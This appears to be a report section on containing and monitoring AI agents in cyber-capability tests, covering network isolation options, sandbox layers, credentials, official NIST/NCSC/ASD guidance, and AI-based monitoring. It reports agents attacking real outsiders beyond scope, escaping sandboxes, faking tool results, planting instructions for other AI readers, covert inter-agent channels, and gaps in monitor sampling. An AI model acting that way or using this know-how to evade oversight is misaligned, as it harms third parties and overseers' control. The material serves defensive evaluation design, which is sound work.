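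| Stored copies of websites and software packages | Whether the agent can find, install and adapt public tools | Anything nobody copied; sites that need a live response | An agent may attack the storage service, which is dangerous if the service has its own outside connection |
| Simulated internet, with invented services and people | Whether the agent leaves its task, deceives people or attacks suppliers | How real people and systems would react; conduct that depends on the agent believing the targets are real | Small for outsiders if the simulation is sealed; evaluators may misread the results |
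| Monitored gateway with an allowlist | Work that depends on a few live services | Attacks that need any other site | An agent may misuse a permitted site or attack the gateway |
| Open access with supervision | Performance in conditions closest to a real attacker's | Ability without outside help, if the agent looks up answers | An agent may harm someone before staff can react |

A practical drawback of full physical isolation is that the model has to run inside the platform. For a closed model, the developer must either hand over the weights or host the isolated platform itself. Otherwise, the platform needs a link to the developer's servers, which the operator has to secure.

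Stored copies are cheaper, and they give agents the tools they need, which was AISI's reason for allowing a connection. OpenAI's package service was meant to do the same, but it was itself connected to the outside. A collection that staff load in advance and that cannot fetch anything new avoids this weakness. Some agents will then fail because a package is missing, so the operator should log package requests and add the missing ones before the next run.

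An allowlist offers less protection if a site on it lets users post. GitHub, the code-sharing site where AISI's agents acted against real people, would be an obvious candidate for the list because it hosts so many public tools. An agent that can only read such a site is much less dangerous than one that can open an account and write to its users.

When a test environment has open internet access, limiting harm depends heavily on how quickly supervisors respond. AISI ended its runs within an hour of the alert, which is quick for a security team, but ending a run can't undo a message that someone outside the test has already read.

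Diario TI proposes that evaluators use these arrangements in order, starting with simulated networks and copied services, then moving to monitored environments with authorised destinations and decoy data. They would connect to outside systems only in exceptional cases, with a list of permitted destinations and human approval for any action that changes something. This seems right, especially if the host also makes evaluators say which question the safer arrangement failed to answer. Stored copies are probably enough for most measurements of skill, but a simulated internet is worth building to test how an agent will behave towards outsiders.

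### AISI withdraws its agents' access

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has moved a long way towards isolating its test environments from the internet. In August it said that it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, and that evaluators would now have to justify internet access instead of getting it by default. On 1 October it announced that it had tightened those controls and reassessed the design of its tests and their environments. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* describes the new policy as a decision to run future evaluations without internet access. The December runs on Zero Energy fit that description, though the August rule would still allow exceptions.

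As part of the redesign, AISI is also adding checks that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route. Its designers are to assume that a capable model may go beyond its task, and to limit in advance how far it can get. According to OpenAI, the July instructions identified the networks in scope and several systems that were out of scope, but gave no explicit rules for using the open internet.

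So far AISI seems to have lost little by taking its test environments offline. Zero Energy still clearly separated the two GPT-6 models from GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI can no longer see what agents do to real outsiders, but it has tried to study that in simulation.

### Whether a simulation can reveal what happened live

On 28 September AISI published a study of supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that the target relies on. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports that a pre-release version of Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off, and the targets were outside the scope of the task.

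OpenAI had reached a more favourable conclusion, that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both findings could be right, since OpenAI was describing restrictions in general and AISI was describing one kind of attack. The 9 September revision of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

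Anthropic built three simulations of its own for an assessment it published in September. The first was a capture-the-flag exercise with no solution inside the permitted scope. The second was a set of ordinary programming tasks that an agent could finish only by probing or breaking its sandbox. The third was a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag exercise | Attempted sandbox escape | Attacked the simulated Hugging Face |
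|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

These simulations reproduced behaviour first seen live, including malicious packages and attempts to deceive code reviewers. But the results depend heavily on the scenario. Sonnet 4.6 looks much safer than Mythos 5 in the capture-the-flag exercise and slightly worse in the sandbox tasks. Anthropic also warns that the absolute rates are probably too high, because an automated auditor was trying to bring out bad behaviour. The rate for Mythos 5 in AISI's live runs was much lower.

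The zeros in the last column are hard to interpret. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encourage cheating attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, so the scenario can lead a model to attack. However, Anthropic tested its own models, while the real attack came from OpenAI's models working in a large group.

All these simulations came after the incidents, when their designers knew what to look for. Anthropic got no warning from its tests before release, and had never tried a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution in scope. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* similarly reports that an earlier model's most concerning behaviour emerged only when Anthropic's staff used it internally under monitoring. Simulation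 has therefore been useful for checking whether a known behaviour persists in newer models, but much less useful for discovering new behaviours.

That leaves a gap, but evaluators don't have to connect their tests to the open internet to fill it. The Institute for Security and Technology recommends releasing models in stages and monitoring them in use. This also exposes outsiders to some risk, but the agents would be doing ordinary work with their safeguards on, rather than trying to break into something.

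### What an agent believes about its targets

A simulated test reliably predicts an agent's real conduct only if the agent would act the same way outside it. An agent that assumes everything is simulated may attack real targets. One that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, because it expects someone to judge it. Barnett and Thiergart add that such an agent might deliberately underperform.

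When Anthropic first disclosed its incidents, it said its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they mistook the targets for part of the simulation. In September Anthropic partly withdrew this explanation, admitting that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. Its researchers had since returned to the transcripts, changed the evidence at chosen points and let the models continue from there.

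They also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each output the model had received while publishing its malicious package. Out of context, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in only about 1% of its actions. So it could recognise the evidence, but mostly failed to do so while pursuing its task.

Stronger evidence that the target was real changed what Mythos 5 said more than what it did. When it was about to settle on its plan, such evidence raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, roughly as often as before. It reliably abandoned its original route only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package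 in 22% of replays.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When researchers interrupted it with questions, it said in 89% of answers that the company was real, and in 75% that it had permission to access the company's system. Further proof that the company was real did not change its behaviour. A banner saying that access was not permitted reduced the share of replays in which it acted against the site from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero. Clearly stating what was in scope would have helped this model more than making the simulation more convincing.

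In the original incident, the internal research model stopped by itself after recognising a real company. But when Anthropic replayed the transcript from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

On 23 October AISI published a study of its own incident, in which Mythos 5 had been similarly inconsistent. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent reasoned that GitHub was probably real but apparently concluded that the developers it was targeting were part of the test. In the study, researchers gave the model a summary of its actions and either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the model attacked just as often when they edited the summary to say the target was a real person unconnected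 with the test. It would agree that an attack was harmful and then carry it out.

Anthropic found that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models (reported by Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

AISI's result seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a plain statement stopped Mythos 5. The statement's position may explain the difference. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder of the task's scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. AISI put its correction in a summary of past events, where it may have had less effect. The two studies also used different incidents, so this is only a guess.

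Recognising a test doesn't always make an agent behave better. In Anthropic's simulated capture-the-flag exercise, the model had said that the situation was fake in some way in every run with severe harm. An agent has a reason to behave well if it thinks someone is judging its conduct, but it may behave worse if it thinks nobody can get hurt. Because the models were right that the simulation was fake, Anthropic can't yet tell whether the 31% and 33% for the newest models reflect a correct judgement about a harmless exercise or the same biased reasoning that led Mythos 5 to attack real systems.

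Disguising the test better may not solve this. The OpenClaw agent worked out who was running it even though AISI had initially blocked almost all of its outside connections. Isolation protects outsiders whatever the agent believes, but it doesn't hide the test from the agent.

Evaluators can at least give an agent accurate instructions and a way to stop. When Anthropic changed the research model's instructions so that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model ended the task in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. In the fourth of Anthropic's incidents, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but a misconfigured harness prevented it from stopping. The model then broke into a third party's system.

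## Containing an agent during a test

The virtual machines in AISI's July tests worked, but the agents used the internet access AISI had given them to act against strangers, so better virtual machines would have made no difference. OpenAI's agents started without internet access and gained it by breaking into a service that supplied software packages. They already had narrow rules and broke them, so stricter instructions would probably have made little difference. Containment therefore has to cover everything between the agent and the outside world.

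### Why an ordinary sandbox is not enough

An AI agent with cyber skills can search its sandbox for small configuration errors, including ones that might do no harm for years because ordinary programs never run into them.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) tells operators to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The three US agencies published the guidance on 16 October 2026. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, which the agencies call "super intelligence" agents. In interim advice on 20 August, the UK's NCSC had similarly warned that agents could discover weaknesses in the controls around them, creating a risk of sandbox escape, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

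TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI has since tested its own internal barriers by telling its most powerful models to get past them and reach the internet. Some got out of lightweight virtual machines, and others communicated between machines that were supposed to be isolated from each other. OpenAI then sent patches to several open-source projects, including the Linux kernel and the isolation tools gVisor and Kata Containers. Many organisations use these components, so a government platform built from them might well have had some of the same weaknesses.

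Containment also gets harder as the number of agents grows. If only one agent in 10,000 would find a particular flaw, the chance that at least one finds it in a test with 20,000 agents is about 86%. If the agents can communicate, the rest can then use it.

Adding layers of containment helps only if the layers fail for different reasons. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent has a 1% chance of getting past each of three layers. If those chances are independent, its chance of getting past all three is one in a million. If there is also a 0.1% chance of a flaw shared by all three, such as an administrator password that opens all of them, the overall chance rises to about one in a thousand. A fourth layer with the same password would barely reduce it. An operator should therefore spend more effort on removing shared weaknesses than on adding layers.

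In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate recommended "multiple, overlapping layers" of security for AI agents (ASD, 2026). Overlap is necessary, but even two layers that overlap completely can fail together if they run on the same software under the same administrator.

Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said in a statement on the summer's incidents that relying on detection alone after the fact would not be enough.

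### Task instructions

The innermost control is the agent's instructions. The American agencies ask operators to state the scope of the task and any restrictions or rules of engagement. For a network attack, that means naming the networks the agent may attack, forbidding contact with anyone outside them, and explaining how to end the attempt if the target can't be reached. The NCSC's reasoning, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, is that agents may pursue a goal in unwanted ways if nobody has clearly defined the goal or the acceptable means.

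Instructions prevent misunderstandings. In Anthropic's replays, an explicit note from the operator always stopped Claude Opus 4.7 from attacking a real company. But instructions work only if the model follows them, and about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack that their instructions ruled out. Clear instructions take almost no effort to write, so there is no good reason to omit them, but the rest of the platform should still protect outsiders if the agent ignores them.

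### Permissions and credentials

Minimal permissions limit what an agent can do. The American agencies want operators to give an agent access only to the information, systems and tools its task requires. The 499 signatories of an open letter, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argue that operators should weigh each permission against their own limited ability to predict what a model will do, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026).

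The NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the credentials it needs, preferably short-lived ones. A credential that expires after an hour is of little use to an agent that finds it in an old log the next day. The NCSC also advises organisations to count keys, access grants and open login sessions as part of an agent's "blast radius", meaning everything the agent could damage.

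Cyber ranges complicate this advice because stealing credentials is often part of the task. The range has to contain passwords for the agent to find, and the operator must make sure that none of them works anywhere else. A builder who copies a configuration file from a real system could leave a working key in it. Long tests complicate the advice too, because a run on Zero Energy can take 15 hours, and the harness would have to renew a one-hour credential many times without letting the agent renew it.

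An operator can set an expiry only on credentials it issued. If the accounts that AISI's agents passed to one another in July were on outside services, AISI could not have made them expire. Only a network restriction would have prevented the agents from opening or using them.

### Containers, virtual machines and separate hardware

One way to separate an agent from the computer it runs on is to put it in a container, which restricts what it can see of the machine. The agent's programs still use the same kernel, the core of the operating system, as everything else on the machine. Containers start quickly and cost little, which is useful when a test needs hundreds of them. Their security depends on whether the kernel has an exploitable flaw and whether the operator has granted unnecessary privileges.

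A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on a hypervisor, a program that imitates a whole computer. An agent that takes full control of the virtual machine's operating system still has to get past the hypervisor. This makes a virtual machine a much stronger barrier than a container, but OpenAI's tests show that it can fail. Lightweight virtual machines are designed to combine this separation with the speed of containers.

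An agent on separate hardware shares no hypervisor or processor with other systems, so it can reach them only through whatever network or storage connects them. Physical machines are expensive, though, and slower than virtual ones to wipe and rebuild after each attempt. Separate hardware also doesn't protect against a badly configured network.

How much isolation an operator needs depends on what else is on the machine. A container may be enough to separate two targets in the same range, because an agent that crosses between them has only reached another part of the exercise, although its score may be wrong. A container alone is too weak to separate the range from the operator's other work when the model has strong cyber skills. Operators should use virtual machines for this, and for the most capable models should also keep the range on physical servers that hold nothing else.

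AISI has published much of its own testing software. It added a sandboxing toolkit to its Inspect framework in August 2025 and released more of its evaluation software in June 2026. Other operators can save months by starting from these tools, but they have to configure the software themselves. InfoCom reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 got past the restrictions of a sandbox based on AISI's framework and copied test answers from GitHub.

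### Measuring how well a sandbox holds

A "sandbox" can be anything from a loosely restricted program to an isolated building, so operators need a way to compare sandboxes. In March 2026, AISI published SandboxEscapeBench, which it describes as the first benchmark to test systematically whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. It measures an agent's ability to escape containers, under conditions meant to keep the test safe.

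Another approach is to grade the sandbox. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of the software company Coder recommends a taxonomy that appeared in March 2026 and is still under community review. It divides a sandbox into seven layers, including the separation of the agent from its host machine, the network boundary and the handling of credentials. Each layer gets a strength score:

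| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing enforces the limit |
| 1 | The program inside can simply ignore the limit |
| 2 | Software enforces the limit; the program inside can't bypass it, but an operator could change it |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can undo it once it is in place |
| 4 | The limit is structural |

A scale like this would make procurement easier. For instance, a government could require at least a 3 on every layer instead of asking for a "secure sandbox". But a good grade describes the design, and an operator can still make a mistake setting it up. The grades also don't show whether two layers share a weakness.

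The same article argues that the attack on Hugging Face would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. This is only partly convincing, because OpenAI's agents used flaws that were unknown at the time. Careful configuration could have limited what the agents gained from those flaws, but it wouldn't have removed them.

To know how much safety margin a test has, an operator needs to measure both how strong the sandbox is and how well the agent can escape it. A benchmark result applies only to the models tested, so last year's model failing to get out of a container is weak evidence that this year's model would fail too.

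### The agent, the harness and the model server

The NCSC advises organisations to separate the agent's machine, the supporting infrastructure and the service that runs the model. On a testing platform, the supporting infrastructure includes the harness.

If the harness runs on the agent's machine, an agent that takes control of that machine could change its score, delete logs or extend its time limit. Running the harness on a separate machine prevents this, provided that only the harness can open connections between the two.

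The harness still has to read what the agent writes. In AISI's July tests, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*, one agent planted malicious instructions where it thought other AI systems might read and follow them. An operator that uses AI models to summarise or score runs may therefore be giving them text that contains an attack. According to the National Law Review's summary of the American practices, the agencies warn of this risk for monitoring models in particular. A summarising model should have no tools and no access to anything outside the run it is reading.

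The model server also needs separation because anyone who controls it may be able to copy the weights or run the model without supervision. The American agencies single out these possibilities when they ask operators to map the ways an agent could keep itself running. Separation depends on the harness and the server exchanging only text.

### Single-use machines and communication between agents

Where possible, the American agencies want operators to use single-use infrastructure and to keep communication between agents to intended channels.

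Giving each agent a new machine doesn't isolate it from earlier agents if they share storage or a package server. OpenAI's agents used a shared package service to exchange messages, and AISI's agents left messages on a public website that AISI couldn't wipe. An operator should therefore list everything that survives from one attempt to the next, and either remove it or make it read-only for agents.

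Isolating agents from each other limits the damage that one successful agent can do. If one of 1,000 agents finds a flaw and can tell the others, the operator may have to deal with all 1,000 instead of just one. Agents that can communicate can also divide the work, as some of OpenAI's agents did.

Some tests study cooperation and need several agents to communicate. The operator can provide one logged channel that is used only for the test and removed when it ends. Closing every other channel is difficult, as OpenAI found when its models communicated between isolated machines. According to TechCentral.ie, the company tries to block covert channels and has also built systems to detect them.

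### Blocked networks, allowlists and gateways

Both the American agencies and the NCSC favour allowlists, with everything else blocked. The American agencies would also route any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway, and the NCSC mentions "service-aware proxies". An ordinary firewall may detect only that a machine is contacting a permitted website. A service-aware proxy can distinguish between actions on that site, so it could let an agent download a file from a code-sharing site while blocking it from opening an account or posting a message.

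These controls can stop an agent from reaching third parties even if it ignores its instructions and controls the machine it runs on. They depend on a short allowlist, a secure gateway and limits on what the permitted services can reach. GitLab, which sells a sandbox for coding agents, warns that every service on an allowlist extends an agent's reach, because an agent that takes over the service can use its connections. GitLab's product always permits four destinations, even if the operator lists none. An operator should check which destinations its own products permit by default.

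Some network services can give a model a route to the internet even though they don't look like internet access. On 20 September 2026, one of OpenAI's models reached the web during training through a misconfigured DNS server, which translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI suspended its main training work for almost two weeks. It now trains its most advanced models on a stored copy of the web, but says complete isolation isn't feasible because some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections.

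The open letter's signatories go further and want disconnection from the internet to be the initial default for models that can find and exploit software flaws. Where a test needs a connection, the NCSC advises operators to make it as easy as possible for outsiders to recognise the traffic as theirs. A company that finds an agent probing its website would then know whom to contact, though this wouldn't contain the agent.

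### Shared services are part of the outer wall

Agents could reach OpenAI's package service, which could reach the internet, so the service was part of the outer boundary. The same can be true of DNS servers, log collectors, update services and the tools staff use to manage machines remotely.

The operator can find these components by drawing every connection on the platform and marking each machine that both an agent and the outside world can reach, directly or through other machines. The best solution is to remove one of those two connections. For example, staff can fill a package server in advance and then disconnect it from the outside. A service that must keep an outside connection needs the same care as the outer firewall, with little software, prompt patches, its own credentials and another barrier behind it. Giving each attempt its own copy of the service also prevents agents in different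 attempts from communicating through it.

Several customers can also share a configuration. Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to one issue in a single evaluation scenario, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. A simple check could have found Irregular's open connection, but OpenAI needed a second barrier that would hold after an unforeseen attack.

### What the official guidance covers

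The American practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. The NCSC's advice, which it calls interim, is for anyone building or operating AI agents. ASD's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November 2026, is the only one of the three written specifically for testing models' cyber capabilities. Its main audience is the senior leaders who authorise such tests.

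The American column below covers practice 1, on technical controls. The ASD column lists the points the agency highlights in its summary, and the NCSC column lists the advice reported in Infosecurity Magazine and Professional Security. A control left blank in either of these two columns may still appear in the full text.

| Control | NIST, NSA and CISA | ASD | NCSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | State scope, restrictions and rules of engagement | Don't rely on prompts alone | Define goals and acceptable means clearly |
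| Permissions and credentials | Only the access the task needs | Limited permissions; short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly | Separate identity for each agent; limited, short-lived credentials |
| Isolation of the machine | Single-use infrastructure where possible | A secure, controlled environment | A robust sandbox; agent, infrastructure and model service kept apart where possible |
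| Network | Strict allowlist where possible; monitored gateway | Consider how an agent could misuse network access | Blocked by default where possible; allowlist or service-aware proxy; identifiable traffic |
| Communication between agents | Intended channels only | – | – |
| Copying of weights or unsupervised use of the model | Map and restrict the channels | – | – |
| Attacks on the controls | Expect them frequently | Contain unexpected or unauthorised activity | Warns that agents may find weaknesses and escape |
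| Checks before use | Attack the controls with people and AI systems | Model the threats; test emergency shutdown | Model the threats, then choose extra controls |

The three agencies agree on most of the basics. All want limited access, and none relies on the model's good behaviour alone. The NCSC is the most specific about separating components, and the American agencies about groups of agents and the weights. Practice 1 has no rule on how long credentials should last, which the other two agencies address. An operator could reasonably combine the three sets of guidance.

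The larger gap is that Practice 1 sets no measurable standard. It doesn't specify when a container is enough and when an operator needs virtual machines or separate hardware. It also sets no minimum number of layers and no test of their independence, although the paragraph introducing the preparation practices mentions defence in depth. The phrase "where possible" also lets an operator decide that a control is too expensive.

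The field is new and the American agencies expect technical solutions to keep changing, which are good reasons to avoid precise rules. But vague guidance is hard to enforce, and the National Law Review expects the voluntary practices to become the benchmark for whether an organisation acted reasonably. The open letter proposes an international body for containment standards and a published record of containment failures. The record would be useful even without the standards, since operators currently learn about each other's failures mostly from press reports and occasional disclosures. CREST, a non-profit that accredits security firms, has launched a standard for testing AI systems, but it covers the competence of the testers rather than how securely a dangerous agent is contained.

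### A design for a network-attack test

Suppose a government operator wants to run ten attempts on a simulated company network of 20 machines. The developer has switched off the model's refusals and classifiers and serves the model from its own computers. The agent starts with access to one machine in the network and has 24 hours.

The task needs public hacking tools but no live websites, so the test can run without internet access. The instructions name the networks in scope, rule out everything else and tell the agent how to stop. They don't mention isolation unless staff have checked it that day. Each layer around the agent should then hold after one particular failure:

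| Layer | Setup | Single failure it should survive |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Passwords in the range work nowhere else; the agent's own access ends with the attempt | The agent ignores its instructions |
| Virtual machines | Each of the 20 machines has its own, created for one attempt and then destroyed | The agent takes full control of a machine in the range |
| Dedicated servers | They hold this attempt and nothing else | The agent gets out of a virtual machine |
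| Package store | A new copy for each attempt, filled in advance, with no route out | The agent takes over the store |
| Harness | On separate servers; it opens every connection to the range and treats all replies as untrusted text | The agent takes over a server that hosts the range |
| Outer boundary of the range | Two different firewalls with different administrators, both blocking all traffic to the internet | One firewall has a flaw or a wrong rule |
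| Model link | A gateway passes only requests to the model and its replies, counts them and cuts off any excess | The agent takes over the harness |

If an agent attacked the package store as OpenAI's agents did, it would gain control of a machine that contains public tools and has no outside connection. It could spoil its own attempt, but it couldn't find messages from other agents or leave any for them, because each attempt has its own store. If a staff member opened one firewall by mistake, the other would still block the traffic. This protects against the type of error behind the Irregular cases, as long as the same person can't make the same mistake on both.

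The administrators are the most likely weakness that the layers share. If one account can manage the servers, the harness and both firewalls, an agent that obtains it can get past nearly every layer in the table. The operator should use separate accounts on separate computers that the range cannot reach. A management tool with access to everything would undo that separation.

The model link is the hardest part to secure, because it has to stay open and carries text that the agent helped to write. The gateway can reject anything in the wrong format and limit how much an agent that has taken over the harness can use the model. It can't detect harmful content in a correctly formatted request, so the developer has to treat incoming text as hostile too. Running the model on the platform would remove the link, but the operator would then have to protect the model's weights.

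The main drawback of the dedicated servers is that they slow testing. If the operator has one set and runs the attempts one after another, ten attempts take ten days plus rebuilding time. That fits within the 30 days of access that the American order allows, but leaves less time for repeats. Running all ten at once would require ten sets.

A single-step exercise with a much weaker model doesn't need all of this. Virtual machines, a blocked network and fake credentials would usually be enough. But as models improve, the operator has to move tests into the stronger design before the weaker design fails.

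### Testing the containment before a run

The simplest check is to try every forbidden connection from the agent's machine just before the test starts. A script can try to reach an outside server owned by the operator, the harness network, the other ranges and any other service that should be unreachable. If any connection succeeds, the run shouldn't start. This check would probably have caught the misconfiguration at Irregular within minutes, and it takes so little effort that an operator can repeat it before every attempt.

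The platform also has to block a test from running when its protection is missing. GitLab warns that its sandbox may fail to start in some circumstances, in which case the agent's job runs without it and the log shows only a warning. GitLab has added a setting that makes the job fail instead, although it can't guarantee complete isolation for customers who supply their own software images. A testing platform should block unprotected jobs from the start, since nobody reads every warning in a test with thousands of runs.

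These checks find known mistakes. To find unknown ones, the American agencies recommend having both people and AI systems attack the controls before operators use them. They add that operators should use AI systems for this only where an action outside the test's scope couldn't harm critical systems. This is difficult in practice, because the operator must already have a secure environment to test whether its controls work.

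An operator can test containment in stages. People test the outer boundary first. The operator then builds a copy of the inner layers with no outside connection, no real credentials and nothing valuable inside, and lets agents attack it. AISI did something similar when its staff asked leading models to look for problems in a staging version of its research platform. The operator connects the model link and any other service the real test needs only after fixing the problems the agents find.

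OpenAI's tests used hundreds of billions of tokens, at least 2,000 times the limit AISI sets for a single attempt on its ranges. A small institute may not be able to afford tests of that size, and would benefit if developers published their findings and patches, as OpenAI partly did.

OpenAI says its monitoring now catches every attempt to get past its security, but the company couldn't count an attempt that nobody noticed. It also acknowledges that more powerful models may find weaknesses the company doesn't know about.

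Containment tests have the same limitation as capability tests. If no agent escapes, the operator knows only that these agents failed with the time and money they had. The operator should therefore repeat the test when it hosts a clearly stronger model or changes the platform, and should sometimes bring in outsiders who didn't design the platform.

Some flaws will emerge only after the tests end. SC Media suggests that an evaluator should be able to tell a customer, months later, whether the customer's runs used a configuration later found to be faulty. To do that, the operator must record which version of every component ran, which settings applied and who approved them. Without that record, it would have to treat every run since the last known good configuration as a possible incident.

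## Monitoring, stopping and restarting tests

No containment is certain to hold, so an operator also has to notice when an agent leaves its task, stop it quickly and decide when testing can restart. AISI ended its July 2026 runs within an hour of an alert, but by then its agents had been acting against outsiders for three days. The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests, creating fake identities*.

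### What the operator watches

According to the National Law Review, the practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026 include monitoring four layers: the model, the harness, the machine and the network.

A model's reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. Before Mythos 5 published its malicious package, its reasoning included doubts about doing so, and a monitor reading that text could have raised an alarm in time. But a model's reasoning doesn't include everything it is about to do, and an outside operator sees the raw reasoning only if the developer provides it.

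The harness records the agent's commands and their real results. This record is more reliable than the agent's own account, since some of OpenAI's agents faked tool results. The harness should also record actions that the platform refused, because 50 attempts to make forbidden connections are a warning sign even if they all fail. Monitoring on the machine can detect new programs, new accounts and changed files that the agent never mentions.

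A network monitor can detect problems from traffic alone, without analysis of the agent itself. According to Business Standard, an agent's use of Tor, which anonymises internet traffic, first triggered the security alert in AISI's July tests. On a platform with no outside connection, a simple rule can trigger an alarm at any attempt to reach the internet. That rule will miss harm carried in permitted traffic, such as an attack on the link to the model.

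The agencies also recommend "canaries", which are decoys meant to catch agents that have got past their boundary. A canary might be a fake password that no legitimate task uses. Stealing passwords is often part of the exercise on a cyber range, so the operator would have to put the canaries outside the range.

A co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the four layers leave out accounts and access tokens, which an agent uses to act on other people's services. The objection has some merit, because AISI's agents passed accounts to one another, and the services where an agent logs in keep records that it can't easily alter. But those records usually belong to someone else, so the operator may see them only after an incident.

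### From an alert to a stop

Fixed rules, AI models and people can each do part of the monitoring. On 29 October, OpenAI described how it divides this work, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Small classifiers called activation probes look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity, and OpenAI sets them to flag too much rather than too little. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened, checks the purpose of the test and can run code in isolation to examine the evidence. Human responders take over when a case may need intervention.

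OpenAI skips the probes for its most advanced training runs and sends their activity straight to the reviewer. The reviewer reads it at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. The company is moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes, because a long turn could otherwise go unread for hours.

A government platform could copy most of this, but activation probes need access to the model's internal activations. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, the developer would have to run the probes and pass on the alerts. The platform's operator would then partly depend on the developer to report problems with its own model.

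In June, OpenAI's staff let an ExploitGym run continue after an alert. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical boundary, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring adds an estimated 20% overhead to the computing it covers.

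OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the July attack. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is OpenAI's own result, on an incident its staff had already studied in detail. The September incident with the DNS server is better evidence because it was new. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

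Even an hour can be too long, as it was for the 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's malicious package. The platform has to block actions that nobody can undo, such as publishing software or writing to a stranger, until someone approves them.

For everything else, evaluators can stop early without losing much, because a typical run on Zero Energy costs less than $200 and takes less than a day. A developer in the middle of a large training run would lose much more from a false alarm. The agencies recommend setting a policy beforehand for how to respond to each kind of event and enforcing that policy automatically, which suits a testing platform well.

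### Using AI models as monitors

Chris Painter, METR's president, told a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September that agents often act too quickly and do too much for people to supervise them in detail (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Companies therefore use AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

A rough calculation supports him. AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt comes to about 75 million words, which would take 5,000 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even if nine-tenths of the text were repetition, the rest would take 500 hours.

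AI monitors may make the same mistakes as the model they watch. Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that its real targets were simulated, and a monitor built on the same model might accept the same reasoning. What the monitor reads also matters, since in Anthropic's replays fresh copies of Mythos 5 recognised most of the evidence that the agent had missed. An operator could therefore use two monitors, one that reads the agent's reasoning and another that sees only its actions and their results. At least one should come from a different developer.

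Agents can also tamper with monitoring by deleting logs or planting instructions in them for the AI model that reads them. The agencies therefore want operators to keep agents away from monitoring processes and logs. A simple rule based on the number of outside connections is useful partly because planted instructions don't affect it.

The cases a monitor misses are the hardest to study, because nobody knows how many there are. OpenAI further reviews a random 5% of the activity that its probes do not flag. This sampling is much more likely to catch repeated misbehaviour than a single act. If the reviewer recognised every problem it saw, an agent that misbehaved once would have a 5% chance of being caught, while one that misbehaved in 20 pieces of activity, each sampled independently, would have a 64% chance of being caught at least once.

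Outside tests have found weaknesses too. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the advocacy site secureainow, reports METR's finding that companies' monitors catch many problems but have serious gaps. AISI has a team that attacks developers' internal monitors, and in July it published early lessons and open problems from that work.

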